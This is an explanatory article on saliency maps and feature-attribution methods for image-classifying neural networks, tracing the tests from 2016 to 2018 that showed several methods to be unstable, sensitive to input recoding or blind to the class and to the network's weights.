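# How failed saliency maps fed doubt about neural network interpretability

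## Saliency maps and feature attributions up to 2017

A saliency map is a picture of how much each part of an image mattered to a neural network's decision. If a network labels a photograph "gazelle", the map is bright where the pixels counted towards that label and dark where they did not. Saliency maps are one kind of feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a score for how much it mattered to a model's output. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), "interpretation" and "explanation" in deep learning mostly meant methods of this kind before foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. From 2017 onwards, tests showed that several of these methods produced convincing pictures that depended little on what the network had learned, which added to a wider debate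 about whether anyone can usefully interpret neural networks.

The need for such methods became pressing in 2012, when a deep network, AlexNet, beat its competitors by a wide margin at ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), a chapter of course notes, explains why such networks are hard to interpret. Older interpretable models compute their output from meaningful inputs, such as age or heart rate, in few enough steps for a person to read. A deep network takes too many steps to follow, and its inputs are single pixels that mean little alone. Researchers therefore trained the network first and looked for an explanation afterwards. Such a post-hoc explanation can look convincing but be unfaithful, meaning that it poorly reflects what the model computes.

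### The network as a function

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers x, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a list of scores, one for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training sets the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine the calculation. After training, the score S(x) for each class is a fixed function of the image.

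The gradient of that function, ∂S/∂x, is also a list with one number for each input value. The i-th number is the rate at which the score would change if the i-th input value changed by a tiny amount and all the others stayed fixed. The gradient therefore measures the score's sensitivity only to very small changes in the given image. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, so a gradient map takes very little compute.

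Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned this into a picture. Their reasoning started from a linear score, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that linear function are the gradient:

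gradient: E(x) = ∂S(x)/∂x

To make the map, they took absolute values and, for a colour image, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. They expected the bright pixels to fall on the object.

At about the same time, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a cruder method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. As Bau describes it, they slid a small grey square across the image, plotted how much the class score dropped at each position, and found that the label "Pomeranian" depended heavily on the dog's face. This takes hundreds of runs of the network for one image, so it is slower than gradient methods. The grey square is also an arbitrary choice; a circle or a blur could be used instead.

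### Repairs to the gradient

Raw gradients had two known faults. Their saliency maps were noisy, with bright specks scattered over the image, and the gradient could be zero even for a very important feature.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-line example of the zero-gradient problem, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU(z), the standard nonlinear unit in these networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. As x rises from 0 to 1, f(x) also rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, an effect usually called saturation.

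One simple modification multiplies each gradient entry by the input value (⊙ means entry by entry):

input×gradient: E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S(x)/∂x

Practitioners already multiplied coefficients by feature values in linear models, where each product is that feature's contribution to the total. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help in the saturated example, since 2 × 0 is still 0. It does make the maps sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) warned in *SmoothGrad* that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. A sharp black-and-white edge in the input can produce an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. And if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the network relies on it.

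Sundararajan and colleagues' own remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the difference between the two:

integrated gradients: Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

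In the saturated example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always sum to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

The case for integrated gradients rested on axioms. One, sensitivity, requires that if an input and baseline differ in a single feature and produce different predictions, that feature gets a non-zero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, even if their internals differ. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that most existing methods violated at least one of these axioms. They also claimed a kind of uniqueness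 for their method, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to this claim, and they supply new sets of axioms that single out the method.

Smilkov and colleagues went after the noise. They fixed one image and moved a very short distance away from it, so short that a person could not see the difference and the network's answer stayed correct, and found that the partial derivatives at a pixel still swung sharply. A gradient at one exact point therefore seemed less informative than an average over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad takes that average over n copies of the image with random noise added:

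SmoothGrad: E(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∂S(x + gₖ)/∂x, with each gₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies changed the maps little. The same averaging works with any other gradient-based method.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had instead altered the backward pass. In ordinary backpropagation a ReLU unit passes a signal down only if the unit's own input z was positive on the forward pass. Guided backpropagation adds the condition that the signal R arriving from above must be positive too. With 1[·] equal to 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the unit passes down:

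ordinary gradient: 1[z > 0] × R

guided backpropagation: 1[z > 0] × 1[R > 0] × R

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every unit, so its map cannot show evidence against a class. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is an "imputed" gradient, not a true one, but recommended the method because it produced sharper pictures. It later failed the 2018 randomization tests.

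Grad-CAM gave up fine detail. A convolutional network's last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps A¹, A², and so on, small grids in which each cell still corresponds to a region of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, averaged the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, added up the grids with those weights, and set negative values to zero:

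weight of map k: aₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, where Z is the number of cells

Grad-CAM: E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ aₖ Aᵏ)

Grad-CAM computes its map on a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in the networks tested, so the map looks blurry over the image, but it was meant to be specific to the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog", while Grad-CAM marked one animal or the other. This was a bad sign for guided backpropagation, since a map that barely changes with the class cannot explain why the network preferred one class. Multiplying the two maps together gives guided Grad-CAM, which combines fine detail with the class-specific region. Bau points out that Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification, and that its averaging rule is used because it works in practice.

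Other widely used methods include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), LIME and SHAP. LRP redistributes the prediction score backwards, layer by layer, to the input according to fixed rules. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that its common ε variant equals input×gradient up to a scaling factor, if one ignores a term for numerical stability. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. According to the summary in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019), LIME samples inputs near the one in question, records the model's predictions for them and fits a sparse linear model to those predictions; features with large coefficients count as important. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value from game theory to score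 a feature by its average effect on the prediction when it is added to every possible group of the other features.

### One linear model, several answers

A linear model shows how these definitions differ. Let f(x) = w·x with w = (2, −1). At the input x = (1, 4), f(x) = 2 − 4 = −2.

The gradient of f is w at every point, so input×gradient is w ⊙ x. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from the baseline x′ to x. This average is also w, so the attribution is (x − x′) ⊙ w. It equals input×gradient if the baseline is all zeros, but not if the baseline is (1, 1), where f equals 1.

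| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Change in output from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 | no baseline |
| Input×gradient | 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 (taking zero as baseline) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The rankings disagree even though this model is easy to understand. The gradient ranks feature 1 first, input×gradient ranks feature 2 first, and the second baseline gives feature 1 zero attribution because the feature's value equals its baseline value. All three results are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a feature, input×gradient measures how much the feature adds to the total, and the baseline method measures how much it adds to the difference from the baseline output.

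*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the source of the randomization tests, gives a different formula for integrated gradients on a linear model, (x − x′) ⊙ w/2. The 1/2 is an error that comes from writing the gradient along the path as wα instead of w, then integrating α from 0 to 1. In the example above, with the zero baseline, this formula would give (1, −2), which sums to −1 although the output changed by −2, so completeness fails. The error matters little for the paper's argument, because its general definition of integrated gradients is correct and halving every score changes neither the ranking of features nor the look of a map rescaled for display.

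### How researchers judged the maps

Researchers mostly judged saliency maps by looking at them. Smilkov and colleagues said they had no ground truth to measure against, so they followed earlier practice and checked whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background, and whether a map for "monkey" highlighted the monkey in a picture that also contained a spoon. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background.

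Much of how a saliency map looked depended on display settings. Smilkov and colleagues found that ImageNet maps were clearer when they showed the absolute values of the gradients, but that the sign was useful for handwritten digits, which were always white on black. A few pixels with extreme gradients could make the rest of a map almost entirely black unless researchers capped the values, for example at the 99th percentile. These settings were sensible, but they were chosen by what looked right to a person.

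Researchers also scored saliency maps numerically, most often by how well they located objects. They drew a box around the bright region and compared it with a box drawn by a person. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest this way and got a 46.4% error rate with five guesses allowed, against 29.9% for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on image labels, without object positions. On a later network, VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured 56.5% localisation error for the top guess with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. In a related test, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest point lies on the named object.

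Such results show that gradients carry information about where objects are. They are weak evidence of faithfulness, because the maps were scored against the object's location and not against what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues, for example, applied integrated gradients to a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and the map also highlighted pixels on the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, a good map should highlight pixels outside the bounding box, which would lower its score. A map that always marked the object would score perfectly even if the network relied entirely on the background.

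A better test of an attribution was to randomly change the intensities of the pixels it scored highest and measure how far the class score fell. A good attribution should produce a large drop. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered images look unnatural, so the score may fall just because the network was not trained on anything like them.

Some papers also tested their methods with users. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues ran experiments in which people used LIME to decide whether a classifier deserved trust.

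All of these were substitutes for a ground truth that nobody had. Datasets label photographs with what they show, such as "gazelle", but not with the true importance of each pixel to a given network. Wang and colleagues pointed out that infinitely many sets of d unknown scores fit a single prediction, and that "importance" has no rigorous definition that would choose among them. As a result, nobody could tell why a map looked odd. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the specks in a gradient map could be a defect of the method or could accurately show that the network depended on scattered pixels.

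Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the data. The axioms rule out some methods but still leave more than one. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole output to x₁, the smaller value, while the Shapley approach gives each feature half. Both divisions account for the full output, and Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, extends this point to every method of this type. Each defines importance through its own assumptions, so a heatmap means little until those assumptions are stated.

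### Doubts that came first

Scepticism about interpretability is older than the evidence against particular saliency maps. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that the task was underspecified. Papers gave varied and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models, disagreed on what made a model interpretable, and often simply declared their own models interpretable. He also questioned the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to measure it. They wrote that researchers either took a system's usefulness in an application as proof that it was interpretable, or assumed that a class of models, such as rule lists, was interpretable and then optimised within it.

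These were complaints about definitions, aims and standards of evidence. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes both papers that way, and dates the technical shortcomings of the methods it examines to the years after them. A reader could accept everything Lipton wrote in 2016 and still believe that a saliency map showed which parts of an input the network relied on.

Another doubt was whether interpretability is needed at all. This was debated publicly on 7 December 2017 in Long Beach, at a symposium on interpretable machine learning held during NIPS (now NeurIPS), the field's main annual conference. NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* page advertised a moderated debate with arguments on each side, but NIPS's official entry for it, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), gives neither the motion nor the sides. Simard and Caruana were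 also among the organisers, according to the proceedings, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). A second-hand account in *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a debate on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning, with LeCun arguing that it is not; the post's author knew of no recording. LeCun's reported position does not depend on whether saliency maps work, because someone can think that thorough testing of a model is enough even if perfect explanations are available.

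## The first reliability failures, 2016–2018

Researchers also tested saliency maps without a ground truth, by changing something that should or should not affect the explanation and checking whether the map changed. Between 2016 and 2018, these tests revealed three faults in popular methods. Some maps depended on which numbers represented black and white, some changed drastically after a tiny change to the image, and some looked nearly the same regardless of which class they were supposed to explain.

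### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, began with a change that has no effect on a network's predictions. They added a fixed vector m to every input, for example by coding black as −1 and white as 0 instead of 0 and 1. A first-layer unit computes w·x + b before its nonlinearity, so the shift adds w·m. Subtracting the same amount from the bias b cancels it:

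w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

All later activations then stay the same, and so do the output and its gradient. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the saliency map should stay the same too, a requirement they called input invariance.

A linear model with w = (2, −1) and bias 0 shows how a saliency method can fail. At x = (1, 3), its output is 2 − 3 = −1. Keeping the output the same after shifting the input by (1, 1) requires a bias of 0 − (2 − 1) = −1.

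| | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 3) | (2, 4) |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Output | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Input×gradient | (2, −3) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline left at (0, 0) | (2, −3) | (4, −4) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted too | (2, −3) | (2, −3) |

Both input×gradient results correctly split up the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at zero, though they look contradictory. The scores sum to −1 for the original model, which outputs 0 at (0, 0), and to 0 for the shifted model, which outputs −1 there. The outputs at zero differ because the shifted model's (0, 0) corresponds to (−1, −1) in the old coding. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that DeepLIFT and occlusion match input×gradient on a linear model with a zero baseline,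 so they share the problem.

Kindermans and colleagues ran their test on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. The network classified 98.3% of digits correctly both before and after the input shift. The gradient and guided backpropagation maps stayed identical, while those from input×gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with a zero baseline changed. Integrated gradients passed the test with an all-black baseline, because the value for black moved from 0 to −1 along with the data. Whether SmoothGrad passed depended on the method it was averaging.

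The gradient passes easily because in the linear example it is (2, −1) whatever the bias. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) treats this insensitivity to bias terms as a shortcoming and proposes maps that also include the biases' contributions.

The shift need not be the same at every pixel. When Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard pattern to every digit, integrated gradients failed with the black baseline as well. They then designed a shift to make input×gradient produce a hand-drawn cat, by setting (x + m) ⊙ ∂S/∂x equal to the drawing and solving for the shift m. They capped the shift at ±0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the cat still appeared in the maps from input×gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with both baselines. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution, which takes its reference point from the covariance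 of the data, was unaffected.

This would be a rather artificial attack, since someone would have to alter both the preprocessing and the network's biases. Kindermans and colleagues acknowledged that normalising the data to counter the shift would fix many of the methods, though they expected this to fail against other transformations. The problem seems more likely to arise by accident, since two teams could code the same images differently, train equivalent networks and get different explanations.

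### What the shift test shows about baselines

A simple defence of integrated gradients is to shift the baseline by m along with the input. The difference between input and baseline then stays the same, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and so do the gradients along the path between them. This holds for any network and any fixed m, including the checkerboard and the cat.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had already proved this principle for a family of path-based methods in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, where they called it affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain that a model's attributions should be the same in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, provided that the input, the baseline and the model are all converted. In their test, Kindermans and colleagues had made the equivalent change to the input and the model but left the baseline at zero.

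In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argued that it was unfair to compare a black baseline, which moves with the data, to a zero baseline, which stays fixed. Tan found that shifting the zero baseline restored the original map, but reported that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift. That conflicts with the algebra, which is the same for uniform and uneven shifts, so the cause is probably the experiment's set-up rather than the method.

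The defence makes integrated gradients consistent, but it does not determine which baseline to use. The shade that an all-zeros baseline represents depends on how the data is scaled. Tan rescaled MNIST so that black was −0.42 and white 2.82, which made zero a dark grey, about 13% of the way from black to white. The problem is worse for input×gradient, because its reference is always zero and the user cannot change it.

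Tan points out that an all-black image may carry no information for a person but does for a network that distinguishes black images from white ones. Tan proposes using as the baseline the input for which the network's class probabilities are most even. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several other baselines and finds implicit assumptions in each.

### Small changes to the image

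Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and changed single images, by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers already knew that such adversarial perturbations could make a network mislabel an image. Ghorbani and colleagues kept the label fixed and looked for the perturbation δ that altered the map most:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε and the same predicted class

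Here I(x) is the map, scaled so that its scores sum to 1, and D measures the difference between two maps. The search took 300 small steps per image. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen region.

They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores inputs by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They mainly used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a pre-trained network, classified correctly. They also used CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images, with a network they trained themselves. They compared maps by computing the rank correlation between the pixel scores and counting how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000.

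Even random noise, which raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, replaced on average more than 70% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the maps from all three methods. Perturbations found by search changed the maps far more, without changing the label or significantly changing the network's confidence. In one photograph, which the network correctly labelled "trailer truck" throughout, the highlight moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

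The random-noise figure overstates how different the maps looked. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random noise did not substantially change a map's overall shape, although small areas within it were sensitive. For someone who only wants to know roughly where the bright region lies, the greater risk comes from perturbations that an adversary has deliberately searched for.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an adversary could perturb an image until its saliency map matched a chosen target, such as the map of a different photograph. A second term in the optimisation kept the network's output nearly constant. This worked for six explanation methods, including guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, with 100 random ImageNet images for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the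 output was around 0.001. In one demonstration, the map became a line of text saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

### Is the map or the network to blame?

Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the difference between the two maps to the network, whose sensitivity changes over the short distance between the original and perturbed inputs. A gradient map measures sensitivity at one exact input, and they argued that it does so correctly both before and after the perturbation.

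Their mathematics starts from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the score. A small step δ changes the gradient by about Hδ. In a linear model H is zero, so no perturbation can change the gradient. For the simplest curved model, S(x) = g(w·x), the relative change in each pixel's score is

(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

If every pixel changes by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With the overall length of w held fixed, that sum can grow with the number of pixels, so many invisible changes add up to a large one. CIFAR-10 images, which have fewer pixels, were indeed more robust. But the simple model explains only part of the result, because it can't change the ranking of pixels. All its pixel scores change by the same factor, so the map is unchanged after rescaling, and only a more complicated network can produce a new ranking.

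Dombrowski and colleagues gave a geometric account that covers such networks. The inputs that produce a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it greatly changes the gradient's direction without changing the output. They proved that this change in direction is at most the surface's largest curvature times the distance moved along it. A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded.

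A function with a single kink, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), is enough to show the effect. The output is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline give the same two results. The Shapley value, with zero standing for an absent feature, changes only from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

Ghorbani and colleagues are right that both gradients are correct, since only the larger input affects the output at each point. The explanation jumps because the function has a kink and the method uses only a single point or a single path, so the function alone does not force the jump. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* makes continuity an axiom, meaning that nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical attributions, and shows that Shapley values satisfy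 it.

Smoothing also helps. Dombrowski and colleagues computed the map from a copy of the network in which a smooth curve, softplus, replaced each ReLU:

softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz))

A small β rounds off the kinks. With β around 1, manipulated images produced roughly the same maps as the originals, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps were much less successful. For a network with one layer, this smoothing is provably equivalent to SmoothGrad with a particular kind of noise. However, the resulting map describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

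Some later readers drew broader conclusions. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) listed the robustness of saliency maps among its myths. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, takes the manipulated maps as evidence that a network's outputs do not determine a unique explanation, because two very different maps fit the same output equally well. This argument is persuasive if the map is supposed to explain the output, but less so if it only reports local sensitivity, because the correct map then differs between the original and perturbed images. Most users want a map that explains the output, and for them the fragility is a real defect of the method, whatever its cause in the network.

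### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation had already given nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in one photograph. In *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) traced this kind of problem to the backward pass. They studied three methods: the plain gradient; Zeiler and Fergus's earlier deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), which discards negative backward signals but ignores which ReLUs were active; and a rule equivalent to guided backpropagation's at each ReLU.

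A backward pass starts from the neuron that the user wants to explain, such as the output for "cat". It also uses a record from the forward pass of which ReLU units were active and which position held the largest value in each small window of a max-pooling layer, the only value that the layer keeps. This record comes from the image and is the same whichever class the user wants to explain.

Mahendran and Vedaldi held the recorded information fixed and started the backward pass from the most active neuron, another neuron picked at random, or a random positive mixture of all the neurons. The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the pass started from deep layers. The recorded information also reveals a good deal about the image. In networks trained to reconstruct the image from its features, adding the ReLU pattern to the pooling positions cut the reconstruction error by 15%.

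The maps were still useful for finding objects. On 4,276 ImageNet images, outlines based on AlexNet's guided-style maps overlapped the true outlines by 55.6% on average, compared with 46.3% for a fixed blob in the middle of the image. The maps highlighted whatever foreground object the network had detected, but users could not select an object by choosing its class.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained where the pictures come from. They began with an untrained network, which has learned nothing that a map could reveal. It has one convolutional layer with N random filters wᵢ, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights V leading to the class scores. If yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, the score for class k is

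Sₖ = Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ ReLU(wᵢ·yⱼ)

The two methods then send the following signals back to patch j:

gradient: Σᵢ Vᵢⱼₖ × 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] × wᵢ

guided backpropagation: Σᵢ max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0) × 1[wᵢ·yⱼ > 0] × wᵢ

The weights V in the gradient are negative as often as positive, so the sum is random noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights. With many filters, the average of these weights is nearly the same for every class, so the formula no longer depends on the class.

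This leaves the average of the filters that responded to the patch. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, and the condition wᵢ·yⱼ > 0 keeps those within 90 degrees of the patch. Their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, so the average points in the direction of the patch. Guided backpropagation therefore recovers each patch up to a scale factor, and the overlapping patches together reconstruct the image. This requires no training, and the result is the same for every class.

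The averaging works with a realistic number of filters because each one covers only a small patch. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimated that about a thousand would keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters produced a clearer picture than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. DeconvNet produced only noise in the simple network, but redrew the image once they added max-pooling, which supplies the missing information about which units were active.

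With trained networks, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduce only part of the image. The filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so patches without those patterns disappear and the picture looks cleaner. The argument that the maps still don't depend on the class is less rigorous for trained networks than for random weights. Nie and colleagues based it on the weights into two randomly chosen units of VGG-16, which had very similar distributions, and then tested it directly. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they made maps for two random classes and measured the distance between them. The distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. They also perturbed a photograph of a panda until the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the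 same.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient, too, depended little on the chosen neuron, whereas Nie and colleagues found it highly sensitive to the class. Their results may differ because they compared maps differently. Two noisy maps can highlight the same object but be far apart numerically because they differ at almost every pixel.

Nie and colleagues concluded that guided backpropagation is in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. That is a little too strong for trained networks, where its maps reflect which patterns the convolutional layers respond to, though not the choice of class.

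Leon Sixt and co-authors extended Nie and colleagues' criticism in *When Explanations Lie* (2019). Many methods that modify backpropagation in effect multiply a long chain of matrices with no negative entries. Such a product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose output points in the same direction whatever class the backward pass started from. They found this convergence in every modified method they analysed except DeepLIFT, and suggested that DeepLIFT avoids it by keeping negative scores. *There and Back Again* (2020) proposed a numerical measure of class sensitivity and a way to increase it for any saliency method.

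### Three separate faults

A saliency method can depend on an arbitrary reference, give unstable results, or be insensitive to the class, and it can have any one of these problems without the others.

| Method | Does recoding the inputs change the map? | Can a tiny perturbation change the map? | Is the map nearly the same for every class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Input×gradient | Yes | Yes | Not tested in these papers |
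| Integrated gradients | Only if the baseline stays fixed | Yes | Not tested in these papers |
| Guided backpropagation | No | Yes | Yes |
| PatternAttribution | No | Yes | Yes |

These failures also need different remedies. Shifting the baseline with the data removes the inconsistency under recoding, and smoothing reduces the instability, but neither restores class information lost in the backward pass. PatternAttribution was the only attribution method to pass every shift test that Kindermans and colleagues devised, yet Dombrowski and colleagues could manipulate its maps at will, and *When Explanations Lie* lists it among the methods that lose class information.

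## The 2018 randomization tests

Nie and colleagues used a network with random weights to explain why guided backpropagation redraws the image. Adebayo and colleagues used such networks to test saliency methods in general, in a paper they published in October 2018 and presented at NIPS that December. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, or trained the network on shuffled labels, and checked whether its saliency maps changed. Several popular methods still produced convincing pictures. In their conference slides, Adebayo and colleagues credited Nie and colleagues with reaching the same conclusions independently.

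### What an unchanged map rules out

A saliency map can depend on the image, on the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) and on its weights. Only the weights carry what the network learned in training. Write E(x, θ) for the map that a method gives for image x when the network has weights θ. If, for random weights θ′,

E(x, θ) ≈ E(x, θ′)

then the image and the architecture are enough to produce the map, and it says little or nothing about what the network learned. Suppose an engineer suspects that a network has learned to recognise huskies by the snow behind them. If the map would look the same with random weights, it would also look the same whether or not the network had this fault, so it can't help the engineer find it.

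The same reasoning applies to the training labels. Shuffling them destroys the relationship between images and labels, so a map that stays the same afterwards can't be explaining that relationship. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the tests are inadequate for any task that depends on the model or the data, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, or explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that the model learned.

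Like the earlier checks, neither test needs a ground truth, but without one both can only reject a method. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and colour the pixels with its output. It would give a new map for every network and pass both tests, although its maps would be worthless. A NIPS referee for the submission by Adebayo and colleagues also wrote that the tests can identify bad explanations but not really good ones.

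### Randomizing the weights

The model parameter randomization test has two versions. In the first, cascading randomization, Adebayo and colleagues began with a trained network and computed the map for an image. They then randomized the weights of the top layer, which produces the class scores, and worked down one layer at a time until every layer, including the one that takes in the pixels, had random weights. After each step, they computed a new map and compared it with the original.

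Randomizing the layers from the top down makes even the first step informative. With only the top layer randomized, the network still has its learned detectors for edges, feathers and beaks, but their connections to the classes are random, so its predictions are useless. A map that explains why the network labelled a photograph "junco" (a small bird that appears in many of the paper's pictures) should therefore change at this first step.

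The second version randomized one layer at a time and left the others at their trained values. This separates the layers' effects, whereas in the cascade a change at the tenth step could come from the tenth layer or from its combination with the nine above it.

The largest network was Inception v3, a widely available ImageNet classifier whose top five guesses include the right label 93.9% of the time. Each of its blocks contains filters of several sizes, so Adebayo and colleagues randomized a whole block at a time, including the biases and the variables that rescale activations between layers. The full cascade took 17 stages. They also trained two small networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. A convolutional network with two convolutional layers reached 99.2% test accuracy on the digits. A multilayer perceptron, in which every unit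 connects to every unit in the next layer, reached 98.7%.

A referee asked how much the results depended on how the weights were randomized. In the published version, the new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, which excludes extreme values, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. The referee also asked what would happen if the randomization ran from the input to the output, and the published appendix includes a cascade in that direction too.

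### Measuring the change

Adebayo and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and also compared them numerically. Their main measure was the Spearman rank correlation, which uses the order of the pixels' scores and ignores their size. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the ranks of pixel i in the two maps, and ā and b̄ are the average ranks, the correlation is

ρ = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)² )

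It equals 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

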